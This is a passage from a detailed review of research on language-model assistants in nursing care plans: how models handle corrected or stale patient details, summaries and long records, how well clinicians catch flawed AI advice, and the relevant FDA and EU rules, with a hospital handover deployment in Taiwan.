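Both prompts reduced the influence of the earlier assessment, but by less than 1.5 percentage points. Assessing the current data first made no clear difference to the average error. Although the warning made the model rely slightly less on the earlier assessment, it raised the average error by 0.39 points and added 3.95 points to the share of snapshots in which the earlier assessment did harm.

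The researchers then tried a rule outside the model. It compared seven respiratory measurements with those from the previous snapshot and counted each meaningful change as a vote that the patient was better or worse. The software used the estimate made with the earlier assessment only if one direction led by at least two votes and the earlier assessment had shifted the estimate in that direction. Otherwise, it used the estimate based on current data alone.

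The rule kept 258 of the 4,580 predictions made with the earlier assessment, or 5.63%. Among the predictions whose accuracy changed, it cut the harmful share from 60.4% to 46.9%. Keeping 258 predictions at random would have left the harmful share at about 60%, so the rule selected better ones. A stricter version that required a margin of three votes kept 1.68% and was not clearly better.

Even with the rule, the average error on this task was no lower than when the model never saw its earlier assessment, and leaving the assessment out was much simpler. A nurse could do something similar by opening a new chat and re-entering the details from the chart. This would remove the old clearance, but also the earlier mention of apixaban unless the nurse re-entered it.

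These effects may be larger or smaller in the assistant a nurse is likely to use. All eight models were open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far from the strongest systems of 2026. The tests of supplied probabilities, new measurements, prompts and the rule used only Qwen3-8B, with its visible reasoning switched off. That model was barely better than guessing at telling which patients would need ventilation. It scored 0.545 without the earlier assessment and 0.541 with it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that can hardly answer a question from the data may rely more on any number in its context than a model that can.

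### Missed changes during a hospital stay

In *CLINICALMC*, Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models on whole hospital stays, using 1,275 Chinese and 5,804 English cases. Each case has several stages, with an average of 3.42 in the Chinese cases and 5.11 in the English ones. At every stage after admission, the model recommends tests, assesses the patient's condition and proposes treatment.

The researchers sorted 200 of the models' errors by hand into five types, including failure to detect a subtle but critical change. In one example, a nine-year-old boy has a fever and neck pain, and his preliminary diagnoses are tonsillitis and an inflamed lymph node. Later notes describe red eyes, a rash and a bright red "strawberry tongue". His C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, has risen from 11.43 to 46.76 mg/L. DeepSeek-V3 proposed eye and skin care and the same dose of fever medicine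 as before. In their note on the error, the researchers called for immunoglobulin and aspirin.

The change in the boy's condition was not very subtle, and the model's advice about his eyes and rash shows that it detected the change. But it added care for the new symptoms without reassessing their cause. A care plan could go wrong in the same way if the model updated the patient's age but not the advice that depended on it.

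Models also proposed worse treatment at later stages than at the first. The overlap between GPT-5-mini's plans and the reference treatments fell from 13.20% at the first stage to 4.71% at later ones in the English cases, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 10.87% to 5.74%. Hou and colleagues attribute this to repeated tests and treatments filling up the records, which makes it harder to work out what the patient needs now. The low percentages partly reflect strict scoring, since medical experts who reviewed a sample of GPT-5-mini's decisions gave them 8.2 out of 10. Most models assessed the patient's condition better at later stages, although their recommendations for tests and treatment got worse.

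In most of their tests, Hou and colleagues gave the models the correct answers from earlier stages. In a smaller test, each model had to continue from its own answers. Scores for three models on the English cases fell by 9 to 14 percentage points, while scores for three models on the Chinese cases rose by 1 to 4 points. The researchers suggest that errors have more chance to build up over the longer English stays.

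This is weak evidence about whether errors carry forward. After a model made one error in a case, the scoring treated all its later answers in that case as invalid, whether or not the error had affected them, so the scoring may have caused some of the fall in English. The test also used only 100 randomly chosen cases and different models for each language.

### Facts scattered across admissions

If a hospital connects an assistant to its records, the model may have to reconcile several stays. *MedLoCoMo* has 100 patient histories, with an average of about 30 admissions each. The researchers used a language model to turn each admission, taken from real records in MIMIC-IV, into a conversation between a doctor and the patient. The conversations in each history total about 1,670 turns on average. They also wrote 17,892 questions with a model's help. Half concern one admission and half several,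 and a third of all the questions have no answer in the record.

| Model | Correct, one admission | Correct, several admissions | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 88.4% | 39.9% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.8% | 31.3% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 44.6% | 38.8% |
| Gemma3-27B | 44.0% | 23.8% | 53.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 37.2% | 12.9% | 64.6% |

GPT-5.1 had difficulty connecting facts from different admissions, for example to describe how a condition had progressed or how often a problem had recurred. A lack of space can't explain its drop in performance, because its context window holds 400,000 tokens and the longest history has about 157,000.

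The researchers list the use of stale evidence as one way models fail, but they don't count it separately. The scoring also treats "not answerable" as wrong when the record contains an answer. Qwen3.5-9B may have beaten the larger Qwen3.5-27B on questions about several admissions partly because it declined to answer less often. We therefore can't tell from GPT-5.1's 39.9% how often it gave an outdated fact and how often it gave no answer. The difference matters on a ward because a nurse who gets no answer knows to check the chart.

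The figures for a single admission are the closer comparison for a short chat about a patient's current stay. The harder questions resemble what a connected assistant would face if the notes showed that the patient's apixaban was stopped during one admission and restarted during a later one.

### Choosing which part of the history to supply

Software doesn't have to give the model the whole history. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of supplying it, using 1,000 questions from *MedLoCoMo* and four small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Mistral-7B gave valid answers to only 179 of the questions when it received the full history, which distorts the overall averages, so the table gives the average for the other three models.

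| What the model received | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, as far as it fitted | 57.4% | 14.0% |
| Most recent admissions | 40.2% | 21.2% |
| Passages similar to the question | 60.0% | 22.0% |
| Extracted facts similar to the question | 47.7% | 23.9% |
| Both passages and facts | 61.8% | 25.4% |

When given only recent admissions, Qwen3-8B answered 83.8% of questions correctly if the evidence came from the end of the history, but 36.1% if it was at least 21 admissions back. When given passages and facts chosen by similarity, it answered 61.1% correctly at that distance.

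Choosing passages improved on using the full history by less than the researchers' overall averages suggest. Two of the models, Llama-3.2-3B and GLM-4-9B, could fit every history in full, and for them the best combination added only about two percentage points on answerable questions. All the methods did badly on unanswerable questions.

One of the paper's examples also shows a risk that the scores don't measure. A patient's doctors stop Coumadin (warfarin, an anticoagulant) because the site of a tube could bleed, and the record shows that they have restarted it six days later. The test question is why they stopped it, so the older passage gives the right answer. But if a nurse asked whether the patient was taking an anticoagulant now, a search for similar text could return the same passage, and the model would report an outdated fact. If the model were given only the latest admission, the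 text might show that the doctors had restarted the drug but not why they had stopped it.

Akinrele and colleagues tested whether models could find evidence, but not whether they could tell which of two versions was current. A system could do well on their questions and still give the nurse last week's medication list.

### Details lost in summaries

A summary saves even more space, but it leaves out details, and which ones depends on the person or model writing it. In *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) measured this loss using four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini, and 385 dialogues based on MIMIC-IV records.

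In the most direct test, the researchers inserted into some dialogues a sentence in which a physician linked a finding to a diagnosis. DeepSeek-V3 then condensed each dialogue into a 500-token summary or prepared notes for one of two memory systems, which store extracted facts for later use. When the four models answered from the condensed versions, they recovered between 0% and 5.3% of the inserted links. The original dialogue contained the sentence each time, so the missing links were lost during condensing, and a better answering model could not have recovered them.

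Other details fared better or worse depending on the format. The ranges below cover all four models.

| What the model received | Laboratory value on a given date | Treatment the patient had received |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 78–84% | 87–97% |
| Up to five visits chosen for similarity to the question | 74–80% | 86–94% |
| Table with an entry for each visit | 89–92% | 51–69% |
| Summary | 35–36% | 35–51% |
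| Last visit only | 12–16% | 14–37% |

The table gave better results than the full dialogue on laboratory values but much worse results on treatments, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. Similarly, a chart extract with fixed fields for age, weight and creatinine might help with the invented patient's enoxaparin dose but omit the apixaban she took at home.

Wang and colleagues also inserted the sentence after the summary was written, so no model could recover it from the summary. The design guaranteed this result, but software that summarizes a conversation once and keeps using the summary has the same problem. If the nurse corrected the patient's age afterwards, the summary would still give the old one. The model could compare it with her correction, which would follow as a new message, but might no longer have the original messages showing where the old age came from.

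In another test, the models had to say whether a record contained a contradiction. Of the 495 records, 455 did, so always answering "yes" would be 91.9% accurate, and no combination of model and format beat that. Because accuracy is misleading when the mix is so uneven, a second measure gave the two kinds of record equal weight. On that measure, where 1 is perfect, the full dialogue scored 0.695 and the selected visits 0.736, compared with 0.478 for always answering "yes". The models therefore had some ability to find contradictions, but with only 40 records free of them, the test is weak evidence of how many unnecessary corrections the models would make.

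## The duty to check, and how well clinicians do it

Language models miss many altered details, even when both versions are in the conversation, so a person often has to catch them. Full clinician verification means that a qualified person compares both the inputs and the advice with the source record before acting. Researchers have tested how well clinicians catch flawed AI advice, but mostly with physicians and with cases in which the patient details were correct.

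### Who answers for the plan

The American Nurses Association's code of ethics holds nurses accountable for their own practice. A nurse who acts on an assistant's plan is therefore responsible for what she does, much as she would be if the advice came from a textbook. The duties in US hospital rules on care plans and drug orders also fall on the hospital and its staff, whoever or whatever wrote the first draft.

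The accountable nurse may not have the information she needs. In the invented case, the day nurse typed 48 instead of 84, but the night nurse gives the care. If the night nurse receives only the printed plan, she can't see the earlier message with the right age. She can see the patient, though, and few people would mistake a woman of 84 for "this 48-year-old woman". But she couldn't tell from the bedside that the apixaban was missing.

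The European Union's AI Act will require companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them, once its rules for these systems take effect. Under the Act, the overseers should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. Software that counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment is generally high-risk, but a general-purpose chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because a nurse asks it about a patient.

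### What US device rules ask of the software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. Its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which programs a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes from the definition of a device. To be excluded, a program must meet all four of the law's criteria. The table applies these criteria to a tool that drafts care plans. It uses the full text of the guidance as transcribed by Innolitics, a consultancy, in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

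| What the software must be intended to do | Applied to a care-plan tool |
|---|---|
| Avoid processing medical images or signals | A typed creatinine result is acceptable, but a continuous stream of glucose readings is not |
| Display, analyse or print medical information | An age or a laboratory result qualifies |
| Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | A draft for the nurse to consider can qualify, but a directive that replaces her judgement can't |
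| Let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation | The nurse must see enough of the basis that she need not rely primarily on the tool |

The last criterion concerns the purpose and design of the software, and a tool that fails it may count as a medical device. The criterion doesn't require the nurse to open the chart and check, and the guidance around it is not legally binding.

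In one FDA example that resembles a care-plan assistant, software drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, using the diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences. A clinician should then review, revise and finalize the plan. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if the software otherwise meets the criteria and offers one recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate. The example relies on the clinician's review as the safeguard but does not explain how she would discover an error in the patient's age.

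A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify because the criteria depend on intended use. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the guidance still covers only software for health professionals and does not address AI specifically. The guidance therefore gives no clear answer for a nurse who uses ChatGPT on her own initiative. A care-plan assistant that a hospital commissions for its wards is much closer to the software the FDA had in mind.

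Time pressure also affects whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation. According to an article in the National Law Review, the FDA will consider both how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it. But Covington notes that the agency has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. A clinician probably has time to review a plan for repositioning a patient every two hours, but may not have time to review advice on a patient who has suddenly started bleeding.

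The recommendations on transparency come closest to addressing false inputs. Frier Levitt, another law firm, reports that the FDA wants the software or its labelling to identify the required inputs, the intended patients and, in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm. According to a second article in the National Law Review, the software should also present relevant patient-specific information, including what is known and unknown. This could help with the invented patient if the page stated that the assistant had no information about anticoagulants. But listing age as a required input on the label can't show the nurse that the 48 in her conversation should be 84.

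### Trained physicians with flawed advice

These rules assume that a clinician who can review the advice will catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) is the trial that most directly tests this assumption for a chat assistant. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically.

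Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into those for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnostic reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Sound advice | Flawed advice in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
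|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The lower scores are averages over all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the physicians in that group did as well as the others on those three, they averaged about 62% on the flawed cases on both measures. This rough estimate better reflects how they did when the advice was wrong.

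About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors. The average drop includes those who did not, so the drop among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

The trial found that physicians scored lower with flawed advice than with sound advice, but it had no group working without AI, so it does not measure how much worse flawed advice is than none. The comparison may overstate the harm, because sound advice may have raised the control group's scores. A physician who recognized a bad recommendation and ignored it would still miss out on that help.

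The result is still concerning because these physicians had been trained to evaluate AI output and had 75 minutes for six cases, probably more time than a nurse has for a revised care plan. They also had a correct description of each patient to compare with the advice. A nurse reading a plan based on the wrong age would have to go back to the chart for one.

### An accuracy rating beside the advice

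The same team then tried to make physicians more selective. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint, Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomized 72 AI-trained physicians. Each physician assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set realistic expectations, and an accuracy rating beside each recommendation with a green, amber or red traffic light. The ratings were based on the average judgement of three models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

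That interval is wide, so the improvement could be small or substantial. It is also unclear which cue helped, because the same physicians received both. A case-specific warning seems more useful than a general accuracy figure when half the recommendations are sound, but testing that would require giving each cue to a separate group.

Ratings from other models can miss errors in the patient data. If all three models receive a description of a 48-year-old woman, they may agree on twice the enoxaparin that the real patient should have, and the plan would still get a high rating. The models could detect the error only if they also received the chart or the earlier message with the right age, and detected the conflict.

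### Nurses and physicians judging wounds

Researchers in Germany have tested nurses directly, although with image-based software instead of a chat assistant. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) studied 223 physicians and nurses who judged whether photographs of wounds showed maceration, the softening and swelling of tissue after long contact with fluid. Participants first judged images without AI, then made 1,338 decisions with AI recommendations, some of which were wrong.

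A correct AI recommendation raised the odds of a correct decision tenfold, while a wrong one reduced accuracy. For a person with a 50% chance of being right, a tenfold rise in odds would increase that chance to about 91%. The effect was larger than that of any personal characteristic in the analysis, including skill without AI, qualifications and work experience. Adding AI made no clear overall difference compared with the first phase, because the help from correct advice and the harm from wrong advice offset each other.

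*Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the group, gives separate figures for nurses. The researchers analysed 210 participants, who each judged six images with AI recommendations. Half the recommendations were wrong, and participants weren't told that they could be. The table shows how often participants accepted the wrong ones, with "not sure" counting as half an acceptance.

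| Participants | Number | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 133 | 39.4% |
| Physicians | 77 | 37.5% |
| With certified wound-care training | 90 | 29.1% |
| Without that training | 120 | 45.8% |

The rates at which nurses and physicians accepted wrong recommendations differed by only two percentage points in the raw figures. After the researchers adjusted for training, skill without AI, gender, age and how useful participants found the system, the physicians' rate was nine points lower than the nurses'. The gap could have widened because more of the nurses had wound-care training, which would have lowered their raw rate.

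In the 2026 paper, profession had no significant effect on accuracy. That analysis covered decisions with both correct and wrong advice, so the two results are compatible. The papers describe very similar designs and may share participants, in which case they are not independent evidence. Together they give little support to the idea that nurses as a group are much worse at catching wrong advice. Relevant training had a clearer effect in the earlier paper, lowering acceptance by 12.5 points after adjustment.

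Clinicians would have made some of the mistakes they accepted from the AI even without it. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (Kücking, Hübner and Busch, 2025) reports that 481 German health professionals who judged 30 wound images without AI were right 79.3% of the time, although a panel of experts had agreed unanimously on every image. The participants and images were different, so subtracting their error rate from the 39.4% would not give the effect of the AI.

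Nurses in these studies could see the wound and the recommendation on the same screen, and they still accepted many wrong answers. To catch a false age in a care plan, a nurse first has to decide to look outside the plan.

Other research with nurses has measured different outcomes. In *Effects of a transformer-based AI-based application to support incontinence-associated dermatitis*, researchers at LMU Hospital in Munich observed 88 nurses caring for wounds, first in the usual way and later with an AI app. They set out to measure how long the work took, the nurses' task load, how well care followed guidelines, and the app's accuracy and usability. A tool could do well on all of these measures even if nurses missed its occasional wrong advice.

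Experience doesn't reliably protect people from wrong AI suggestions either. The narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

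Nurses could come to trust a care-plan assistant in the same way. After several weeks of sound plans, a nurse may check the next one less carefully. The mammogram experiment can't show whether this happens on a ward, because the readers worked with a simulated product that was wrong in 30% of the later cases.

### Unsafe doses in simulated intensive care

The most encouraging result comes from a more realistic study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In it, 38 intensive-care physicians worked in a simulation suite with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the bedside nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation supposedly from an AI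 system.

Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. Physicians said they would stop the unsafe ones 83% of the time if the system were about to give the dose automatically. The figure rises to 92% if it includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably also have stopped the dose. In the 76 cases where a physician reviewed an unsafe recommendation, about 13 doses would have gone ahead without a senior colleague's help, and about six even with it.

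The unsafe advice in the simulation was easier to catch than a wrong age in a care plan, partly because the researchers defined unsafe doses as extreme under- or overdoses. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the stopping rate. By contrast, the doubled enoxaparin dose in the invented case is the normal treatment dose for a patient of the same weight with better kidney function, so it would not look extreme to a nurse who gives the drug every week.

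The physicians also examined the patient and chose their own doses before they saw the AI's. A nurse who asks an assistant for a plan may have no plan of her own to compare it with. The researchers told the physicians that the system had never been tested prospectively, put them under no time pressure and asked each time whether they would stop the dose. Any of these could have made them more cautious, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

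Physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because treatment of sepsis varies widely, but the 29% rate suggests that part of the 83% came from a general willingness to overrule the system.

Physicians with under five years in intensive care requested a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior physicians. These requests helped them stop or escalate unsafe advice 94% of the time, slightly above the senior physicians' 91%. A junior nurse on a night shift could also benefit from asking for a second opinion, provided that a senior colleague is available and looks at the chart as well as the plan.

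In one of the two unsafe cases, the bedside nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to talk the physician out of stopping the recommendation. The attempts failed 95% of the time, but two junior physicians gave way and accepted unsafe advice. The experiment didn't test the reverse, in which a nurse spots the unsafe dose and has to persuade the physician. Festor and colleagues note that nurses in intensive care often adjust doses themselves to reach targets a physician has set, so their ability to catch an unsafe recommendation also matters.

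Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. Their gaze settled on the AI screen 37% more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice, which suggests that the unsafe advice surprised them. They did not look back at the chart or the monitor any more often, or give the AI's explanations any extra attention.

That may have been a sensible use of time for these physicians, because they had just read the chart and its details were correct. It would be a poor habit for a nurse reviewing a chat assistant's plan. If a dose looks odd, the cause may be a mistyped age, and spending more time on the assistant's answer won't show the nurse whether the age is right.

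### A model of nurses' reliance on AI

No trial has measured how often nurses follow wrong advice from chat assistants at different levels of accuracy. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, estimates it with a mathematical model. The model first calculates reliance, the probability that a nurse follows the AI:

Reliance = 0.471 + 0.201A − 0.20E + 0.20C + 0.10AE + 0.10AC

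A is the AI's accuracy from 0 to 1, E is the nurse's years of experience divided by ten, and C is the complexity of the task from 0 to 1. The model then multiplies reliance by the share of AI answers that are wrong:

Error = reliance × (1 − A)

For a nurse with no experience doing a highly complex task, an AI accuracy of 0.7 gives a reliance of about 0.88. Because the AI is wrong 30% of the time, the predicted error rate is about 26%. At an accuracy of 0.9, the predicted error rate falls to about 9%. Keeping errors below 10% requires an accuracy of at least 0.89 for this nurse, but only 0.81 for a nurse with ten years of experience doing a simple task.

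Only two numbers in the model come from data, and none of those data come from nurses.

| Part of the model | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline reliance | 0.471 | Fitted to experiments with crowdworkers |
| Effect of AI accuracy | +0.201 | Fitted to the same experiments |
| Effect of experience | −0.20 per ten years | Assumed |
| Effect of complexity | +0.20 from lowest to highest | Assumed |
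| Two combined effects | +0.10 each | Assumed |
| Error formula | Reliance × (1 − A) | Assumed |

In the experiments, 3,502 people recruited online predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. Tajima fitted the model to nine average results, seven of them read by eye from published graphs. The data support the claim that people follow an AI somewhat more often when it is more accurate. They don't show how a nurse's experience or the difficulty of her work changes her reliance on AI, so the different thresholds for novices and experts follow from Tajima's assumptions.

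Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative for this reason and tests how much they depend on the assumptions. The requirement for a novice with a complex task stays near 0.89 across many variations, mainly because it is almost a matter of arithmetic that an AI people follow most of the time has to be right most of the time.

The error formula also assumes that a nurse who ignores the AI is always right. Tajima's second version adds the nurse's own mistakes. If an experienced nurse with a simple task is right 70% of the time or less on her own, the combined error rate can't fall below 10%, however accurate the AI is. She follows the AI less often, so more of the errors are her own.

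The basic formula also assumes that the nurse follows wrong answers as often as right ones, and this assumption matters more for patient data. The intensive-care physicians did much better, stopping 83% of unsafe doses but only 29% of safe ones. If a novice with a complex task follows wrong answers half as often as the basic formula predicts, the accuracy needed to keep errors below 20% falls from 0.78 to 0.52.

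The basic formula may be more realistic when the error comes from a false input, because the answer gives the nurse no reason to suspect it. But the AI's measured accuracy is then the wrong number to use, because benchmarks usually score answers against the details in the question, and the formula has no term for errors in those details. An assistant that scores 90% on such a test can still be wrong for the real patient every time the nurse types a wrong age that changes the dose.

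### Correct reasoning from a false age

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. The assistant's enoxaparin advice is valid, since the dose follows from the details in the chat, but it is not sound, because the age stated at the start is wrong. That age is the only false statement, so a nurse who checks each step of the reasoning will find nothing wrong.

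| Check | Would it catch the wrong age? |
|---|---|
| Repeating the calculation with the age in the plan | No |
| Comparing the dose with the drug label | No, because the dose is right for a 48-year-old |
| Asking another model to review the plan | Only if it also sees the right age and notices the conflict |
| Asking a colleague to read the plan | Only if she knows the patient or looks her up |
| Comparing the age with the chart | Yes, if the chart is correct |

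Checking the reasoning is still worthwhile because models misapply cut-offs and draw conclusions that don't follow from their own explanations, and a chart check alone would miss those errors. Good explanations can help with this. LMU Klinikum (2026), the university hospital in Munich, describes a randomized study in which radiologists were more accurate when a model explained its diagnosis step by step than when they received a diagnosis alone, a list of possible diagnoses or no AI help. The explanations covered image features and the reasons for and against a diagnosis, so physicians could compare them with their own knowledge.

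A step-by-step explanation of the enoxaparin dose would at least show the number 48, but the nurse would still have to recognize it as wrong or look it up. The day nurse may be especially likely to overlook it if she believes she typed 84.

The trials mostly measured how well clinicians check reasoning. The physicians in Pakistan read correct case descriptions, the wound-care staff saw the real images, and the intensive-care chart was accurate. In each case, the researchers put the error in the advice, so the results don't show how often clinicians catch false patient data. They might catch it less often, since the advice fits the stated details, or more often on a ward where nurses routinely confirm a patient's identity before giving a drug.

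### When a second person checks

Hospitals often ask a second nurse to check a high-risk drug before anyone gives it. In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the answer separately before comparing results with the first. How much this protects the invented patient depends on where the second nurse gets her numbers.

If she takes the age from the assistant's plan, she will get the same clearance as the assistant and agree with the dose, but if she takes it from the chart, the two results will conflict. Both nurses may be equally careful with the arithmetic either way.

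Suppose, for illustration, that each of two nurses would miss one wrong dose in ten. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only one wrong dose in a hundred. But if both work from the same wrong age, the second has the same reason to miss the error as the first. Together they could then miss close to one in ten, and the second check would add little protection.

To find a medicine that the assistant has left out of the plan, the nurse has to go through the medicines in the chart and look for each one in the plan. If she starts from the plan instead, every drug may match the chart, and she will not notice that the apixaban is missing. Checking the chart's list against the plan is part of medication reconciliation, which means comparing a patient's medication lists from different sources and resolving the differences. If the chart lists only drugs ordered in the hospital, she also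 needs the record of what the patient took at home.

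## What is known from real use

Checking a care plan against the chart protects the patient only if the chart is right. Researchers have measured how often charts are wrong, mostly by surveying patients and comparing medication lists. There is less evidence from wards that use language models. None of this evidence comes from a real care-plan conversation in which a patient detail changed, but it shows where wrong details come from and how nurses handle a model's drafts.

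### Errors already in the chart

Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients at three US health systems about clinicians' notes from outpatient visits. They invited 136,815 people in 2017, and 29,656 (21.7%) responded. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year and answered the questions about errors, 4,830 (21.1%) said they had found a mistake. About a tenth of those people called the mistake very serious. The researchers could classify 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes.

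| Type of mistake | Reports (of 356) | Example from a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 85 (23.9%) | Notes kept describing normal breathing after months of difficulty |
| Medicines or allergies | 50 (14.0%) | The dose for an infusion was wrong by a factor of ten |
| Tests, procedures or results | 30 (8.4%) | A summary gave two positive lymph nodes, the full report three |
| Wrong patient | 23 (6.5%) | Staff mixed up the records of two people with the same name |

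The 21.1% is the share of patients who found a mistake, not the share of notes that contained one, and it depends on how many notes they read. Among patients who had read four or more notes, 27% had found a mistake, compared with 10% of those who had read one. The 23 wrong-patient reports don't show how often notes contain another person's details, because they were counted only among the worst complaints. Bell and colleagues also told patients not to count misspellings or typographical errors, so a patient whose age was written as 48 instead of 84 might not have reported it.

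Surveys of other patients give different rates. In *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 79 of 445 patients (17.8%) had noticed an error in their records. In *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, a national survey in Sweden, 1,586 of 3,131 people who had received mental health care (51%) said they had found one. All of these figures depend on what patients notice and who chooses to answer. About 42% of the people in the Swedish survey who found an error or omission did nothing about it, which is one way mistakes stay in records.

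Medication lists are easier to check, since a pharmacist can compare one list with another. *Unintended medication discrepancies across key stages of the in-hospital medication process* covers 215 patients on seven wards of one hospital, on two days in November 2023. The researchers found 449 unintended discrepancies and rated 142 of them potentially severe. Of the 206 that arose at admission, 104 were still in the discharge letter, which shows that errors can persist through a whole hospital stay without a language model being involved.

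Most of these errors seem to be omissions. In *Unintentional medication discrepancies at care transitions*, a study of critically ill older adults, omissions made up 96% of 951 discrepancies. Antithrombotics, the drug group that includes apixaban, were among the most affected. Omissions were also the most common type in *Impacts of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation on discrepancies*, a study of older Jordanian patients, half of whom had at least one unintentional discrepancy. The invented patient's missing apixaban is a common kind of error, and it could already be in the chart before a nurse types anything.

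Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed about 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. Nurses' notes also contained plenty of duplicated text. Copied text can be correct, and repeating a known allergy is useful. But when a nurse or a model finds the same weight in five notes, the patient may have been weighed only once.

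When a nurse's message conflicts with the chart, the chart may be wrong. For example, the patient's daughter may have just told the nurse about apixaban that the chart doesn't list. A model that treated the chart as final would reject the better information. The charted age is probably more reliable than the medication list, because software can calculate it from a date of birth, which staff can confirm with the patient.

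### Model-drafted handovers in Taiwan

In October 2024, three hospitals run by Taipei Medical University began using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to draft the documents that nurses hand over at the end of a shift. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its first three months.

A nurse selects a patient, and the software fetches data from the hospital's record systems, such as laboratory results from the past 48 hours. For each section, it sends the model the relevant data and a prompt written for that section. The model drafts the text, and the nurse reviews and edits it, then clicks "Confirm". One section closely resembles a care plan. Its prompt asks for nursing recommendations that cover priority interventions, monitoring and preventive measures.

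The researchers compared 110,457 handovers from September 2024 with about 327,000 from October to December, leaving out any that took more than 20 minutes. Before the change, the average time per patient ranged from 3.45 to 4.32 minutes, depending on the hospital and shift. Afterwards it ranged from 1.17 to 2.54 minutes.

The nurses probably saved time, but the amount is uncertain. The raw averages differ by about two minutes per patient, while the researchers' statistical model gives a saving of about 63 seconds. The researchers had only one month of earlier data and no comparison hospital. They also reorganized the handover form when they added the language model, and the new form may account for part of the saving. Their estimate of 474 to 981 hours saved per month across the three hospitals could still be too low, because it counts each patient once a month although the logs contain nearly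 five handovers per patient.

How long nurses spent checking is even less certain. The reported average time for reviewing, revising and confirming a draft ranges from about one minute to just over two. But in every hospital, shift and month, that average is about 6.7 times as long as the model took to write the draft. Separate measurements would be unlikely to produce such a constant ratio, so the researchers may have divided the total time by a fixed ratio.

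### What the nurses changed

Nurses edited most of the drafts before confirming them. The share ranged from 51% on October day shifts at Wan Fang Hospital to 86% on December overnight shifts at Taipei Medical University Hospital. Some of the counts look unreliable. At Shuang Ho Hospital, each of the three shifts has the same number of edited drafts in October as in November, although the total numbers of handovers differ.

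A high editing rate shows that nurses didn't click "Confirm" every time. It doesn't show how often the model was wrong, because the researchers didn't separate corrections from clarifications and additions or compare the drafts with a reference version. An unedited draft may have been accurate, or the nurse may have confirmed it without checking. An edited draft can still contain a wrong detail that the nurse missed while rewriting another line.

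The paper describes one specific fault from development, when the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The team told the model not to introduce new values and required nurses to review each draft, but considered the remaining risk unacceptable. They therefore stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly.

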